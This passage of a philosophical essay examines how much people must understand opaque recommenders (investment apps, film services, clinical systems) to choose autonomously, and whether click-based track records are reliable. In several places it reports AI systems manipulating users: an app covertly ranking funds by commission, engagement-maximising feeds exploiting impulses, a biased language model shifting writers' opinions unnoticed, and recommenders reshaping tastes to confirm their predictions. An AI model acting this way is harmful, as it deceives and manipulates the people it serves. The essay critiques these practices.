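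Very little friction would be enough to interrupt the saver's habit. Once a year, the app could show him what he had paid in fees and what a cheap fund that tracks the whole market would have cost and returned. That would take him five minutes and give him a way to check the app's advice without an explanation of the model. But the app's owner would have to build this, and may not want to because it earns commission on some of the funds.

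## How much a person must understand to choose autonomously

A yearly comparison of fees would show the saver whether his app costs too much, but not how it picks funds. He may not need to know how it picks them in order to govern his own choice. Philosophers who write about opacity ask for very different amounts of understanding, which run roughly from weak to strong:

1. Reliability: the app's picks usually turn out well for savers like him.
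2. Purpose: what the app's owner designed it to achieve, and for whom. It could rank funds by expected returns or by the commission they pay.
3. Features: which facts about the fund counted towards the pick, such as its fees.
4. Difference-makers: what would have led to a different pick, such as higher fees or an earlier retirement date.
5. Mechanism: how the model turns its inputs into a score.

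### Who asks for what

Reliabilists such as Durán and Jongsma ask only for good evidence of reliability. Theories of reasons-responsiveness support them up to a point, because someone who follows a reliable source will usually do what the reasons favour. But a saver who hears that the app is right nine times out of ten learns little until he knows what counts as right, and a company will usually measure success by what it designed its app to achieve.

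Theories of reflective endorsement give the best support for requiring that a person know a recommender's purpose. A saver may sincerely approve of following an investment app. But if he would change his mind on learning that it ranks funds by commission, his approval rests on a mistake about what he is following. He could correct that mistake without learning anything about how the model works.

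Bartmann requires a person to know the features used in a recommendation, because he thinks she must be able to adopt the standard behind it as her own. This is also a form of endorsement, but she endorses the standard and not just the source.

A list of features can be accurate and still leave out what matters most. Suppose the app gives fund A 1 point for its fees, 3 for its spread of investments and 5 for the commission it pays. Fund B gets 2, 3 and 0, so A wins 9 to 5. Fees and spread both added to A's score, so the app could truthfully list them and leave out the commission. A would still have won without its points for fees (8 to 5) or for spread (6 to 5), but without its points for commission it would have lost 5 to 4. To learn that the commission decided the pick, the saver needs to know what would have changed it.

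Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that autonomy requires this kind of knowledge. His argument fits best with theories such as Bratman's, which connect autonomy to a person's long-term plans, because planning requires knowing what would change a result.

Hardly anyone asks ordinary users to understand the mechanism, and neither family of theories gives a reason to require it. People govern their choices without knowing how their brains produce them. Knowing the mechanism may not help, either. Vaassen imagines telling a rejected applicant that his application activated node 64879508 of a network and inhibited another node. Even if that explanation were true and complete, he wouldn't know what to do differently. The list is only a rough order of difficulty, because an engineer can have access to every number in a model without knowing which features mattered.

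### People whom a system judges

Vaassen argues that opacity can undermine autonomy even if a system is accurate, fair and open to appeal. He imagines a government that hires using GOV-1, a program that scores applicants' questionnaires. No team of people or rival program picks better candidates. Applicants trust it and can ask for a review by other means, and the government answers for its mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants a government career can't tell whether to study abroad, work for higher grades or keep her post in the student union. She also can't weigh the career against raising a family or learning the sitar, because she doesn't know what the career would require of her.

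The argument relies on Vaassen's causal definition of opacity, under which a system is opaque to someone to the extent that she is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outputs. Roughly, one thing causally explains another if changing the first, while leaving other causes alone, is accompanied by a change in the second or in its probability. Someone who grasps such an explanation therefore knows how to influence the result. People shape their lives partly by influencing the decisions that matter to them, so opacity about those decisions leaves them less able to carry out their plans. Vaassen adds that opacity makes them less responsible for the outcome, because they cannot reliably bring about what they intend.

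He wants applicants to hear about the patterns that hold across many circumstances. They need several, because a change that is easy for one person may be impossible for another. They do not need to hear about every influence. If a Twitter name without numerals raised the chances of a few unusual candidates by 0.02 per cent, nobody would need to know.

Vaassen's examples are about people a system evaluates. If GOV-1 rejects the student, she cannot take the job, so she has to change the system's output to get hired. The viewer can scroll down and watch film A whatever the service recommends, so she doesn't need to know what would move it to the top of the list.

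Part of the argument does apply to her, since many films never reach her screen. If she knew that watching one horror film with her nephew had filled her screen with horror, she could set up a separate profile for his visits. But she can use the search box, so not knowing harms her much less than it harms the student.

For people who choose with a system's help, difference-makers are often more useful for testing a recommendation than for changing it. The doctor in the treatment case couldn't tell whether the system had considered her patient's bad reaction to a related drug when it recommended therapy A. She could find out by deleting the reaction from a copy of the record and running the system again. If its estimate of A's advantage rises, the system had counted the reaction against A. She needs to see the estimate as well as the recommendation, because the system might recommend A both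 times even if it had counted the reaction. The test shows whether the system gave the reaction any weight, but not whether it gave the right weight.

Her patient is closer to the student, because the system both assesses her and helps her choose. If it rules out an operation because of her weight, she may want to know that losing ten kilos would make the operation possible.

Vaassen concedes that revealing difference-makers has drawbacks. If GOV-1 rewards membership of a debating club, students will join to improve their applications, and membership will become a less reliable sign of skill. With recommenders, the people most likely to exploit such knowledge are the sellers. A viewer has no reason to deceive her own film service, but a fund company that knows what the app rewards can make its funds appear to fit. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries that experts who must explain themselves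 to laypeople may limit themselves to reasons laypeople can follow, and Vaassen extends this worry to algorithms. A hospital that insisted on such reasons might have to give up a system that had found a useful pattern nobody could put into words.

### What others owe the person

*Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them* (Rubel, Castro and Pham 2021) starts from how others may treat people. Under its Reasonable Endorsement Test, an action is wrong unless it fits principles that everyone subject to the action could reasonably endorse. Whether people could endorse an algorithmic system depends on how reliable it is, whether it judges them by things they are responsible for, how much is at stake and whether it burdens some people unfairly.

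Their main example is IMPACT, which the public schools of Washington, DC, used to rate teachers. The city fired teachers with roughly the lowest 2 per cent of scores in 2010 and the lowest 5 per cent in 2011. The scores relied heavily on pupils' test results, which poverty affects and teachers cannot control. Rubel and colleagues think that teachers could not reasonably endorse firings based on these scores, but might have endorsed similar scores as private feedback, because much less would have depended on them.

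A teacher could endorse a system without knowing how it works, so Rubel and colleagues argue separately that people have claims to information. One claim protects practical agency, the ability to act on one's plans and values. It applies when a system has restricted a person in an important part of her life and the information would help her correct or limit the damage. Another protects cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's own situation, and it requires only that the stakes be high. Carmen Arroyo's landlord refused to let her severely injured son move in because a screening service had reported a disqualifying criminal record. The report did not say what the record was, and he had never been convicted of anything. By the time she learned the reason for the refusal, she could do nothing useful about it, but she still had a claim to understand what had happened.

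Rubel and colleagues say that music recommendations on Spotify and routes on Google Maps do not restrict people's practical agency. By the same reasoning, the film service doesn't restrict the viewer's. The app doesn't restrict the saver's either, since he can buy another fund. But his retirement matters enough to give him a modest claim based on cognitive agency. It might entitle him to know that an algorithm picked the fund, what the algorithm's main limitations are and which factors mattered most.

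However, these are claims against companies, and people may need understanding that no company has a duty to provide. Spotify might owe a listener no explanation, for example, even if she needs one to choose her music autonomously. A company can also wrong a customer by withholding information that she didn't need in order to choose autonomously.

The Reasonable Endorsement Test also suggests asking for a justification instead of an explanation. An explanation identifies what produced a decision, while a justification gives reasons for accepting it. The doctor may be able to justify therapy A by pointing to clinical trials and the patient's blood results, even if nobody can explain how the system arrived at A. The patient can then assess the therapy on its merits, which a faithful description of the model would not allow her to do.

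But a seller can find some justification for almost any decent option. Fund A's good spread of investments, for example, is a reason to buy it. The saver should ask what justifies choosing A over B, which has the same spread and a better score for fees. Nobody could honestly answer that A serves his interests better, so he can detect a bad recommendation without access to the model, provided he knows that B exists. The question would not help Vaassen's student, because showing her that another candidate was better qualified doesn't tell her what GOV-1 would reward next year.

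Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, focus more on what the decision-maker understands. They argue that people who make decisions about others often have a duty not to base them on black-box systems, and that telling those affected about the system isn't enough to satisfy this duty. A judge who decides on bail by tossing a coin wrongs the defendant even if she tells him about the coin, because she has not given him due consideration. Due consideration requires her to respond properly to his moral claims on how she decides.

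In one of their examples, a neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused the crimes on a defendant's long record and that surgeons have removed the tumour. A system without access to this testimony will rate him as dangerous, however accurate it is on average, and a judge who ignored the testimony would treat him unfairly. If the system is opaque, it is harder for the judge to know which evidence it has missed. An opaque system can also rely on evidence that she ought to set aside. Amazon, for example, abandoned a hiring tool after discovering that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

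Grant and colleagues want decision-makers to guard against such failures by knowing which rules a system in effect follows, including rules that apply to only a few people. This requires knowing more than a list of features but less than the whole mechanism. A reliabilist could reply that careful testing would catch many of the same failures. Grant and colleagues answer that simpler, readable models often perform about as well as opaque ones, so decision-makers may gain little by accepting opacity. This is less convincing for film services, since even the simple factor model in the worked example had no named features to read.

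Grant and colleagues also think that some decisions should be made by a person. In their thought experiment, courts replace each juror with a model that uses the same rules of reasoning as the juror and perfectly predicts how the juror would vote. The verdicts stay the same, yet they find the practice objectionable because no member of the community takes responsibility for the punishment. They suggest that financial advisers who manage the portfolios of inattentive clients also owe those clients a person's judgement.

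On this argument, the doctor differs from the viewer and the saver, who are choosing for themselves. A doctor who accepts the therapy the system recommends without reading the file fails her patient even if the therapy is right. If she studies the case and then follows the system, she has not necessarily failed the patient, since Grant and colleagues allow that a judge can consult a black-box system and still give a defendant full consideration. They also accept that a system's benefits may sometimes outweigh the duty to give such consideration.

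In *Personal autonomy as an ethical foundation for opaque algorithmic decision systems*, Lara (2025) makes a similar concession about systems that distribute goods and services. Lara grants that opacity in principle erodes autonomy but denies that this always makes it wrong to leave a decision unexplained. A person can lose some autonomy without anyone wronging her. Suppose an opaque system picks the better therapy for 90 patients in 100 and a readable one for 80. Most patients would probably give up some understanding for that difference, but far fewer would if the readable system picked the better therapy for 89.

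### Competence and authenticity

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, consider people who use decision-support systems. They point out that someone can be autonomous in most of her life but not in a particular domain, such as prescribing drugs. Autonomy within a domain requires competence (the ability to make informed judgements there) and authenticity (the values guiding those judgements are really her own).

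Competence includes knowing when to rely on a tool and when to question it. A radiologist can see that a patient has breathed during an MRI scan and that the image will be poor. AI systems rarely give such signs. Buijsman and colleagues argue that without these signs, a doctor's feelings of certainty no longer match how well she is doing, so she may rely on the system too much or too little. Her competence can also decline over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite a study in which financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers and their own procedures as they relied more on AI.

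The doctor knows from the system's record how often it is right in general, but she wants to know whether it tends to fail in cases like this one. She can learn that without learning why it picked A. A warning that the patient differs greatly from those in the training data would help, and engineers already have methods for detecting such outliers.

Authenticity raises a different problem. Buijsman and colleagues accept that people's values change throughout their lives, but they hold that a person must at least be able to become aware of a change, since otherwise she cannot judge whether it fits who she is. They cite an experiment in which people used a language model biased towards one side to help them write about whether social media is good for society. Participants' posts, and the opinions they gave afterwards, leaned towards that side. Only 10 per cent noticed the bias when it matched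 their existing opinion, and 30 per cent when it conflicted with it. The experiment tested a writing assistant, not a recommender, and does not show that the new opinions lasted. But it makes it plausible that people can absorb a system's bias without noticing.

For recommenders, the condition seems easy to meet. A viewer whose taste has drifted towards melancholy films could discover this from a yearly summary of what she watched, and then decide whether she minds. She would not need to know which features the service had used. The summary might not show that the service caused the change, but she can still ask whether she endorses her new taste.

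Buijsman and colleagues recommend warnings and friction, but they emphasize giving people and systems separate tasks. In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan independently, and the hospital called the patient back if either found something suspicious. This took less work and detected more cancers than having two radiologists read each scan. The radiologist also kept practising, because she read the scans herself rather than just correcting the machine. When people and systems must share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest that people regularly do it alone.

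They also want organisations to leave people free to disagree. NarxCare, a system used in the United States, estimates how likely a patient is to be addicted to opioids. Its score can include painkillers that the patient bought for a pet. A doctor may know about the pet, but if she prescribes more than the system advises, she risks being labelled an overprescriber and losing her licence. Explaining the score to her would not remove that risk.

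### The film, the fund and the treatment

The five kinds of knowledge are useful to different degrees in the three cases.

| What the person knows | Film | Fund | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Her own evenings supply the evidence | His own results come too late | Tests at the hospital can supply the evidence |
| Purpose | Matters more over years than on one evening | Matters a great deal, because some funds pay commission | Matters a great deal, because longer life and less suffering can conflict |
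| Features | Help her choose by mood | Let him check fees and spread himself | May show that the system had the bad reaction |
| Difference-makers | Help her steer later picks | Show whether his retirement date mattered | Show whether the reaction counted |
| Mechanism | Of no use to her | Of little use to him | Useful to the people who test the system |

One kind of knowledge can partly replace another. The viewer knows from experience that the service suits her, so she can do without knowing the features. The saver has no such experience, so knowing the features is more useful to him. If he knows that the fund is cheap and diversified, he has grounds for buying it that don't depend on the app's record. The doctor may have good evidence of reliability, but it covers patients in general, so she needs to know about features and difference-makers when something about her patient is unusual.

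Knowledge of a recommender's purpose is harder to replace with a good track record. A good record at lengthening lives doesn't help a patient who mainly wants to avoid pain, and she may not realise this if nobody tells her what the record measures. A film service can recommend films that suit a viewer every evening and still gradually take up more of her time than she wants. Rubel and colleagues' remark about Spotify is convincing for a single recommendation, but less so for ten years of them.

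### Should more be required when more is at stake?

It seems sensible to require more understanding for choosing a pension than for choosing a film. The saver could lose £200 a year in extra fees, which comes to £6,000 over thirty years even if his fund never grows. If an hour's reading has a 5 per cent chance of saving him that much, it is worth £300 to him on average. An hour spent researching a film would use up much of the evening that a bad film could waste.

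This shows that the saver should find out more, but not that the choice is less his own if he doesn't. Suppose he puts £10 into the fund on Monday and £50,000 on Tuesday, with the same reasons and knowledge. Tuesday's purchase may be reckless. But if the threshold for autonomy rose with the stakes, Monday's choice could be his own and Tuesday's not, even though he reasoned the same way. People can govern themselves badly, and it is hard to describe them as doing so if every careless decision counts as non-autonomous.

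Suppose the threshold for understanding rises with the risk of a choice. If a therapy will probably save a patient's life, refusing it is much more dangerous than accepting it, so she might understand enough to accept it but not enough to refuse. Her consent would then mean little, if her doctor would have overridden a refusal. Her need to know what she would give up by refusing doesn't justify a higher threshold for refusal, because she also needs to know this to accept the therapy for good reasons, so the requirement should be the same for both answers.

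When a choice can't be undone, people have a reason to get their evidence in advance. A patient cannot undo an operation, whereas a viewer can stop a film after twenty minutes. But the evidence the patient needs may be a well-tested record rather than a deeper explanation. Waiting for an explanation can also have irreversible consequences. A patient with a ruptured appendix may agree to surgery after a two-minute conversation, and it would be strange to say the decision wasn't hers just because she had no time to learn more.

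How personal a choice is also affects what kind of understanding it requires. On some questions, the person's own values determine what counts as a good result, so nobody else's track record can settle them. A system may predict accurately how long a patient will live on each therapy, but she has to decide how much an extra year is worth if she would spend it in hospital. She therefore needs to know what the system is designed to achieve and how the options differ, even if the stakes are modest. But the choice being personal does not by itself make it useful for her to know how the system produces its predictions.

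The case for a sliding scale is much stronger if the scale governs what information others must provide. Rubel and colleagues' claims to information already work this way. They apply to important parts of a person's life and become stronger as the stakes rise. A film service can reasonably offer a short statement of what it optimises, while the owner of a savings app should disclose commissions and let customers see what would change a recommendation. A hospital should be able to show that it tested its system on similar patients. The minimum a person must understand for the choice to be her own can stay fixed and fairly low. She has to know why she is following the source and must not be mistaken about its purpose in a way that would change her mind.

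A choice can be autonomous even though a company wrongly withheld information that would have improved it. A fixed minimum of understanding therefore doesn't excuse a company that meets it with one sentence and keeps everything else secret. Separating what autonomy requires from what should be disclosed also protects people who don't want the details. A patient may tell her doctor that she trusts her and would rather not hear how the system compared the therapies. The doctor should still have that information ready in case the patient changes her mind, but doesn't have to make the patient listen to it before accepting her decision.

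## What recommenders are reliable at

The earlier calculations about the doctor and her system assumed a standard for judging recommendations, since one of the two therapies suited the patient better. Services that recommend films, posts and products rarely have such a standard. They record what people click, watch and buy, and usually count a prediction as correct if people do what the model predicted. A track record of correct predictions in this sense supports deferring to the recommender only if it measures something the person wants.

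### Clicks and valued choices

Suppose a service can show people item X or item Y. Of every 100 people who see X, 30 click on it, and 6 of those 30 value the choice afterwards. Of every 100 who see Y, 20 click on it, and 16 of those 20 value it afterwards.

| Per 100 showings | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 30 | 20 |
| Choices people value afterwards | 6 | 16 |
| Choices people do not value | 24 | 4 |

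A service that maximises clicks shows X, although Y would have given viewers more than twice as many choices that they valued. This can happen even when the service predicts both click rates perfectly, so better click predictions wouldn't help. The service needs evidence about what viewers thought afterwards.

A recommender predicts clicks, but its designers hope to identify preferences. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes this mistake as predicting one thing while hoping for another. It is easy to miss because good predictions of behaviour look like success. The paper's example is a "smart" pantry that learns its owner's preferences from what she eats and restocks the kitchen to match. If she finishes a packet of biscuits every night and wishes she didn't, the pantry will predict her behaviour very well and keep buying biscuits. This could happen even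 if the manufacturer earned nothing from the biscuits.

The viewer's own experience is a better record than the service's click data, because she knows which films she enjoyed. But she never sees Y, so she can't tell what she is missing. If half of the people who clicked on X valued it, she might think the service was doing well, even though Y would be slightly better for viewers, with 16 valued choices to X's 15.

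### The impulsive self and the considered self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what happens when a platform wants to make people happy but can see only what they do. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl.

Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a considered self. A platform shows her a stream of items. With probability p, an item appeals to her impulsive self and she automatically moves on to the next one. Otherwise, her considered self decides whether to stay. After each item, her considered self still wants more with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but they still take time that she could spend elsewhere. Her considered self also decides whether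 to visit the platform at all, taking her impulsiveness into account.

Without impulses, people would leave when they had had enough, so longer sessions would mean happier users. With impulses, a session can also grow because the user fails to leave. Suppose q is 0.9, which means that she wants 1/(1 − q) = 10 items on average. Each of those is worth 2 to her, and the time that any item takes is worth 1. After she has had enough, she watches another p/(1 − p) items on average before one fails to hook her. Her net gain from a visit is:

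10 × 2 − (10 + p/(1 − p)) × 1 = 10 − p/(1 − p)

| | Items she wants | Extra items | Session length | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No impulses (p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Moderate pull (p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 6 |
| Strong pull (p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 19 | 1 |
| Very strong pull (p = 0.95) | 10 | 19 | 29 | −9 |
| No impulses, but items she wants more of (q = 0.95) | 20 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

As the pull grows from nothing to strong, sessions nearly double in length while the user's gain falls from 10 to 1. With a very strong pull, a visit would leave her worse off, so on reflection she stops visiting. The model can explain why some people use a platform heavily and then quit "cold turkey". The platform could not foresee this from session length alone, because the 19-item and 20-item sessions are almost the same length but differ twentyfold in what the user gains.

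According to Kleinberg and colleagues, higher engagement isn't always a bad sign, because some changes to a feed increase both engagement and welfare. Whether a change does both depends on the content that the platform has to choose from.

The model treats the considered self's preferences as the person's actual preferences, which is open to dispute. A viewer may believe on reflection, mostly out of snobbery, that she ought to watch documentaries, but be happier with comedies. A recommender could therefore have a good record when judged by what she would choose in advance and a poor one when judged by what she values afterwards, or the reverse.

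### What behaviour leaves out

Brown argues that social media recommenders frustrate people's second-order desires, which are desires about what to want. Suppose someone scrolling through videos stops at one for twelve seconds. The platform records the same twelve seconds whether she enjoyed the video and wants more like it, watched only because it caught her eye and considers such videos a waste of time, hated it, or stopped scrolling because her spouse was talking to her.

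Brown draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who held that observed choices do not reveal everything about a person's preferences. Someone watching a smoker light up cannot tell whether he is enjoying a well-deserved reward or feels ashamed of having bought another pack. Because recommenders rely mainly on observed choices, Brown concludes that they by design separate what people do from what they want to want.

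An experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, which Brown cites, supports the claim that such a gap exists. Participants could set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78 per cent set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Overall, the experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. This is good evidence that people used their phones more than they wanted to, though it doesn't show how much of the excess came from ranking rather than other features of the apps.

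Brown's conclusion is most convincing for behaviour like a twelve-second pause. But a company could also learn from other behaviour, such as users setting a screen-time limit. In the model with two selves, the considered self decides whether to visit again, so that decision is better evidence of the user's welfare than the length of a visit. A recommender that predicts well can still serve people badly because it learns from the wrong behaviour.

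Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, tested whether algorithms become more biased when they learn from snap decisions. Such decisions are typically more prejudiced than slow ones, so a system that learns from them might pick up prejudices that its users would reject. A laboratory experiment supported this idea. The researchers then audited two Facebook algorithms. People react to posts in the News Feed fairly automatically, but they choose friends from the "People You May Know" list fairly deliberately. The researchers found that the News Feed algorithm was less likely to show white users their Black friends' posts, and less likely to show Muslim users their Hindu friends' posts. They detected no such bias in the friend suggestions.

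This fits their hypothesis, but one algorithm ranks posts and the other ranks people, so another difference between them could explain the result. They also don't claim to know what people truly want. They use "preferences" as shorthand for considered choices, according to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago.

### Asking Twitter users what they wanted

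Few platforms ask people about individual posts, but outside researchers can. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

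The table gives the average difference between the two sets of tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers varied within the chronological set.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with chronological order |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger that the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
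| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

As a rough guide, if the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of −0.18 would mean that users preferred a chronological political tweet to one from the engagement ranking about 55 times in 100. People slightly preferred the engagement ranking overall, so a reversal like the one between X and Y appeared only for political tweets, and it was modest. Twitter's internal experiments had shown that this ranking got people to spend more time on the platform, but someone who judged it by time spent would have missed that users liked its political picks less.

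Milli and colleagues also sorted each person's tweets (about twenty) by whether the person wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten. The result was less angry and less partisan than the engagement ranking, mostly because it dropped tweets from the other political side and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. Asking people what they want may therefore make their feed more comfortable without making it fairer to others.

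Agan and colleagues found that ranking by stated preferences reduced favouritism towards people of the user's own race or religion, which supports the idea that considered choices are less biased than automatic ones. But Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be partly deliberate. If so, a recommender could serve its users' ends very reliably and still have effects that other people have good reason to object to.

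The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also judged every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many of them. The code X released in 2026 still ranked posts by predicted engagement, but details of the system have changed, so the effects may be larger or smaller today.

### Better than no recommender?

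A recommender with the wrong target can still be better than none. Suppose films picked at random from the catalogue would give viewers 2 valued choices per 100 showings. X, the click-maximiser, gives them 6, so someone who would otherwise pick at random does better with X, even though Y would suit her more.

In *Attention, moral skill, and algorithmic recommendation*, Schuster and Lazar (2024) start from Herbert Simon's observation that a wealth of information makes attention scarce. They think the amount of information online has made recommenders necessary for effective agency. They also argue that current recommenders tend to make it harder for people to pay attention to what is morally important. These claims are compatible, and together they support building better recommenders rather than returning to an unsorted internet.

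In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, the philosopher Daniel Villiger (2026) defends following recommendations on the grounds that searching takes time and effort. He points out that nobody can compare the thousands of films on Netflix. It is rational to stop looking once the likely gain from finding a better film no longer justifies the search. Following the top recommendation can therefore be rational even if it isn't the best film in the catalogue.

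Villiger also suggests how a viewer can find out when to stop searching for films herself. She can search for a long time on some evenings and take a recommended film straight away on others. If her long searches usually lead her back to a recommended film, or to one she enjoys no more, she has good reason to skip the search. This test compares how much she enjoys the recommended films with how much she enjoys what she could have found herself, which is the comparison that Raz's theory of authority requires.

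Recommenders can also find things that people endorse but would not have looked for. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a "sapphic" playlist. House could check the idea against her own feelings. Brown also invents a case in which Farah, a progressive Muslim, sees a lot of content for conservative Muslim women, concludes that she must behave like one, and starts to avoid her conservative relatives. The system was responding to her neighbourhood. Farah's mistake was to treat the recommendations as evidence about her own behaviour when she had no way of finding out what caused them.

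### When a record confirms itself

A viewer who has been happy with her recommendations for a year has good evidence that the service predicts her taste well, if her taste hasn't changed. Villiger credits the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin with observing that an algorithm can become more accurate by changing people's preferences to fit its predictions. Suppose the viewer only moderately enjoys a slow, melancholy film, but the service keeps recommending similar ones. She watches them because searching takes time, and she gradually comes to like them. Repeated contact with something makes people like it more, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect.

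A calculation shows how much this weakens her evidence. Suppose she starts out thinking the service is equally likely to have predicted her taste correctly or incorrectly. If tastes never changed, 80 per cent of viewers whose taste it predicted correctly would be happy after a year, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Her being happy would then make it 80 per cent likely that the service was right about her. If a year of exposure instead leaves 70 per cent of the others happy, that probability drops to 80/(80 + 70), or 53 per cent. She enjoys her evenings just as much, but her enjoyment is now almost no evidence that the service was right about her at the start.

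A recommender's track record can also be self-confirming even if users' tastes stay the same. *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (2016) points out that a recommender filters the data it later learns from, so retraining may magnify an early error. If the service never shows the viewer a western, it gets no data showing that she would have loved one, and its record doesn't include the mistake. *Recommending Ourselves to Death* (Robbins, 2023) describes a similar problem in hiring. The employer wants good candidates, but the system counts a recommendation as a success if the employer hires the candidate, whether or not the candidate is good.

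Robbins worries that some companies change people's tastes on purpose. He cites a newspaper report that YouTube built an algorithm called ReinForce to increase viewers' engagement over time by predicting which recommendations would "expand their tastes". He sees this as an attempt to control what people value. But YouTube was responding to viewers who had grown bored with videos similar to ones they had already seen. The algorithm may sometimes have created new tastes and sometimes found videos that people would already have liked.

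Not every change of taste is bad. A teacher who gets a pupil to love opera also changes the standard by which the pupil judges the lessons. The pupil may be grateful, but her love of opera doesn't show that the teacher spotted a taste she already had. To tell discovery from change, a film service could ask viewers to rate several kinds of film, give some viewers recommendations and others random picks for a few months, and then ask everyone again. If only the viewers who received recommendations had come to prefer the recommended kind, this would show that the service was changing tastes.

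Researchers have measured some changes of this sort, mostly in politics. Participants in the Twitter audit felt worse about the other side after reading tweets from the engagement ranking, but the study did not test whether the feeling lasted. Andrew Guess and others, whom Milli and colleagues cite, experimented with the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram and found no significant effect on affective polarisation (hostility between supporters of opposing parties) between two weeks and three months after the experiment began. Several other studies have also failed to find lasting effects of ranking on people's beliefs. Researchers later found that viewers often reached extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had suspected YouTube's recommendations of leading them there.

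These null results count against the idea that a feed can quickly change its users. They don't rule out slower changes, since three months is short compared with the years many people had already spent on these platforms. The experiment on Facebook and Instagram also couldn't measure how ranking affects what people post. Political loyalties may also be harder to change than a taste for slow films. The viewer has a reason not to rely on her satisfaction alone, but she can't learn from these studies how much to discount it.

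### Is there a fact to be right about?

Even if a recommender did not change anyone's tastes, there might be no correct recommendation. Robbins notes that when YouTube picks the next video, viewers have little way to check whether it was the best one to watch. News recommendations are even harder to judge. On 26 July 2022, the *New York Times* still had stories about the war in Ukraine on its front page, while the Google News pages that Robbins saw had none specific to the war. Without arguing that the newspaper was right, Robbins worries that a ranking influences what its readers consider important, and that they may then judge the ranking by standards it helped to form.

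Robbins adds that a learned system relies on past standards and on information a machine can read. People's standards change, as their taste in films does after childhood. And a two-year gap in a CV may look bad until the applicant explains that she was caring for a dying relative. He concludes that people should decide how the world ought to be and use algorithms only to help bring it about. This is persuasive for hiring, where employers can disagree about what makes a good candidate and never see how the rejected ones would have done. It is less persuasive for films, because a viewer can compare the prediction with how much she enjoyed the film.

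Villiger calls a choice easy if a person can in principle rank the options by how much value she expects from them. He makes the generous assumption that an AI system is unbiased and draws the right conclusions from whatever data exist. Such a recommender can make easy choices faster and more accurate. Much of the saver's choice is easy in this sense, since he would rather pay lower fees for the same investments.

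Other choices are hard because the options are on a par, a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang. Neither option is better, but they aren't equally good either, so tossing a coin seems the wrong response. Villiger's example is someone deciding between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher. Chang thinks this person can give herself a new reason to choose one option by committing to it. She might decide she wants to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. Since neither option is better, an AI system can't tell her which one to prefer on that basis, but it can help her think through what to commit to.

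A recommender's record might look good even when the user had no prior preference between the options. Suppose tennis and football are on a par for someone and she commits to tennis. She will choose tennis next time too, just as she would if she had always preferred it, so a system that had recommended tennis would seem to have predicted her taste correctly. If she had committed to football instead, a system that recommended football would have seemed just as accurate.

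The last kind of choice Villiger considers is transformative, an idea he takes from the philosopher L. A. Paul. A woman who has no children cannot know what being a parent would be like for her, and becoming one may change what she values. Villiger argues that a prediction cannot supply this knowledge. It may be based on how much similar people have valued parenthood, but that reflects their values rather than hers. It may also be based on her own behaviour, such as how often she watches videos of babies, but that isn't evidence of how she would value being a parent.

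The objection to using other people's experience seems too strong. Villiger thinks it can be rational to follow film recommendations, which also rely on people with similar histories. Brown, drawing on the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, thinks it is appropriate to ask whether people with similar lives and personalities have had a good experience of parenthood. If nine in ten of them bitterly regretted it, the woman would be foolish to ignore that.

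Villiger has a better argument, which applies even if the prediction is accurate. A woman deciding whether to have a child would still have to weigh her current values against those she would have as a parent. Parents may be glad they had children partly because having them changed what they care about, while people without children may be just as glad of their own choice. A system could predict both kinds of satisfaction correctly and still be unable to determine which life she should choose.

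The patient in the treatment case may face the same difficulty, since Villiger notes that major medical decisions are often transformative. Longer life and less pain may also be on a par for her. If so, even a system that predicts both perfectly can't be right about which therapy is better for her, because that depends on a commitment she has not yet made.

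## Whether people notice when they should stop deferring

A recommender that deserved trust last year may not deserve it now. The saver's app can change owners, and the doctor can see a patient unlike any in the system's training data. Someone who defers deliberately is ready to stop in such cases, but this protects her only if she notices that something is wrong.

Researchers usually test whether people notice when they should stop deferring by giving them advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they follow it. Most of these experiments use tasks with a known correct answer, such as reading scans or solving puzzles. The evidence about films and social media is less direct, because there is no way to establish that someone chose the wrong film.

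### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

Research on automation bias began in aviation. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, researchers later documented the bias in doctors who use decision-support software. The review's clearest estimate of the effect comes from an experiment on mammography.

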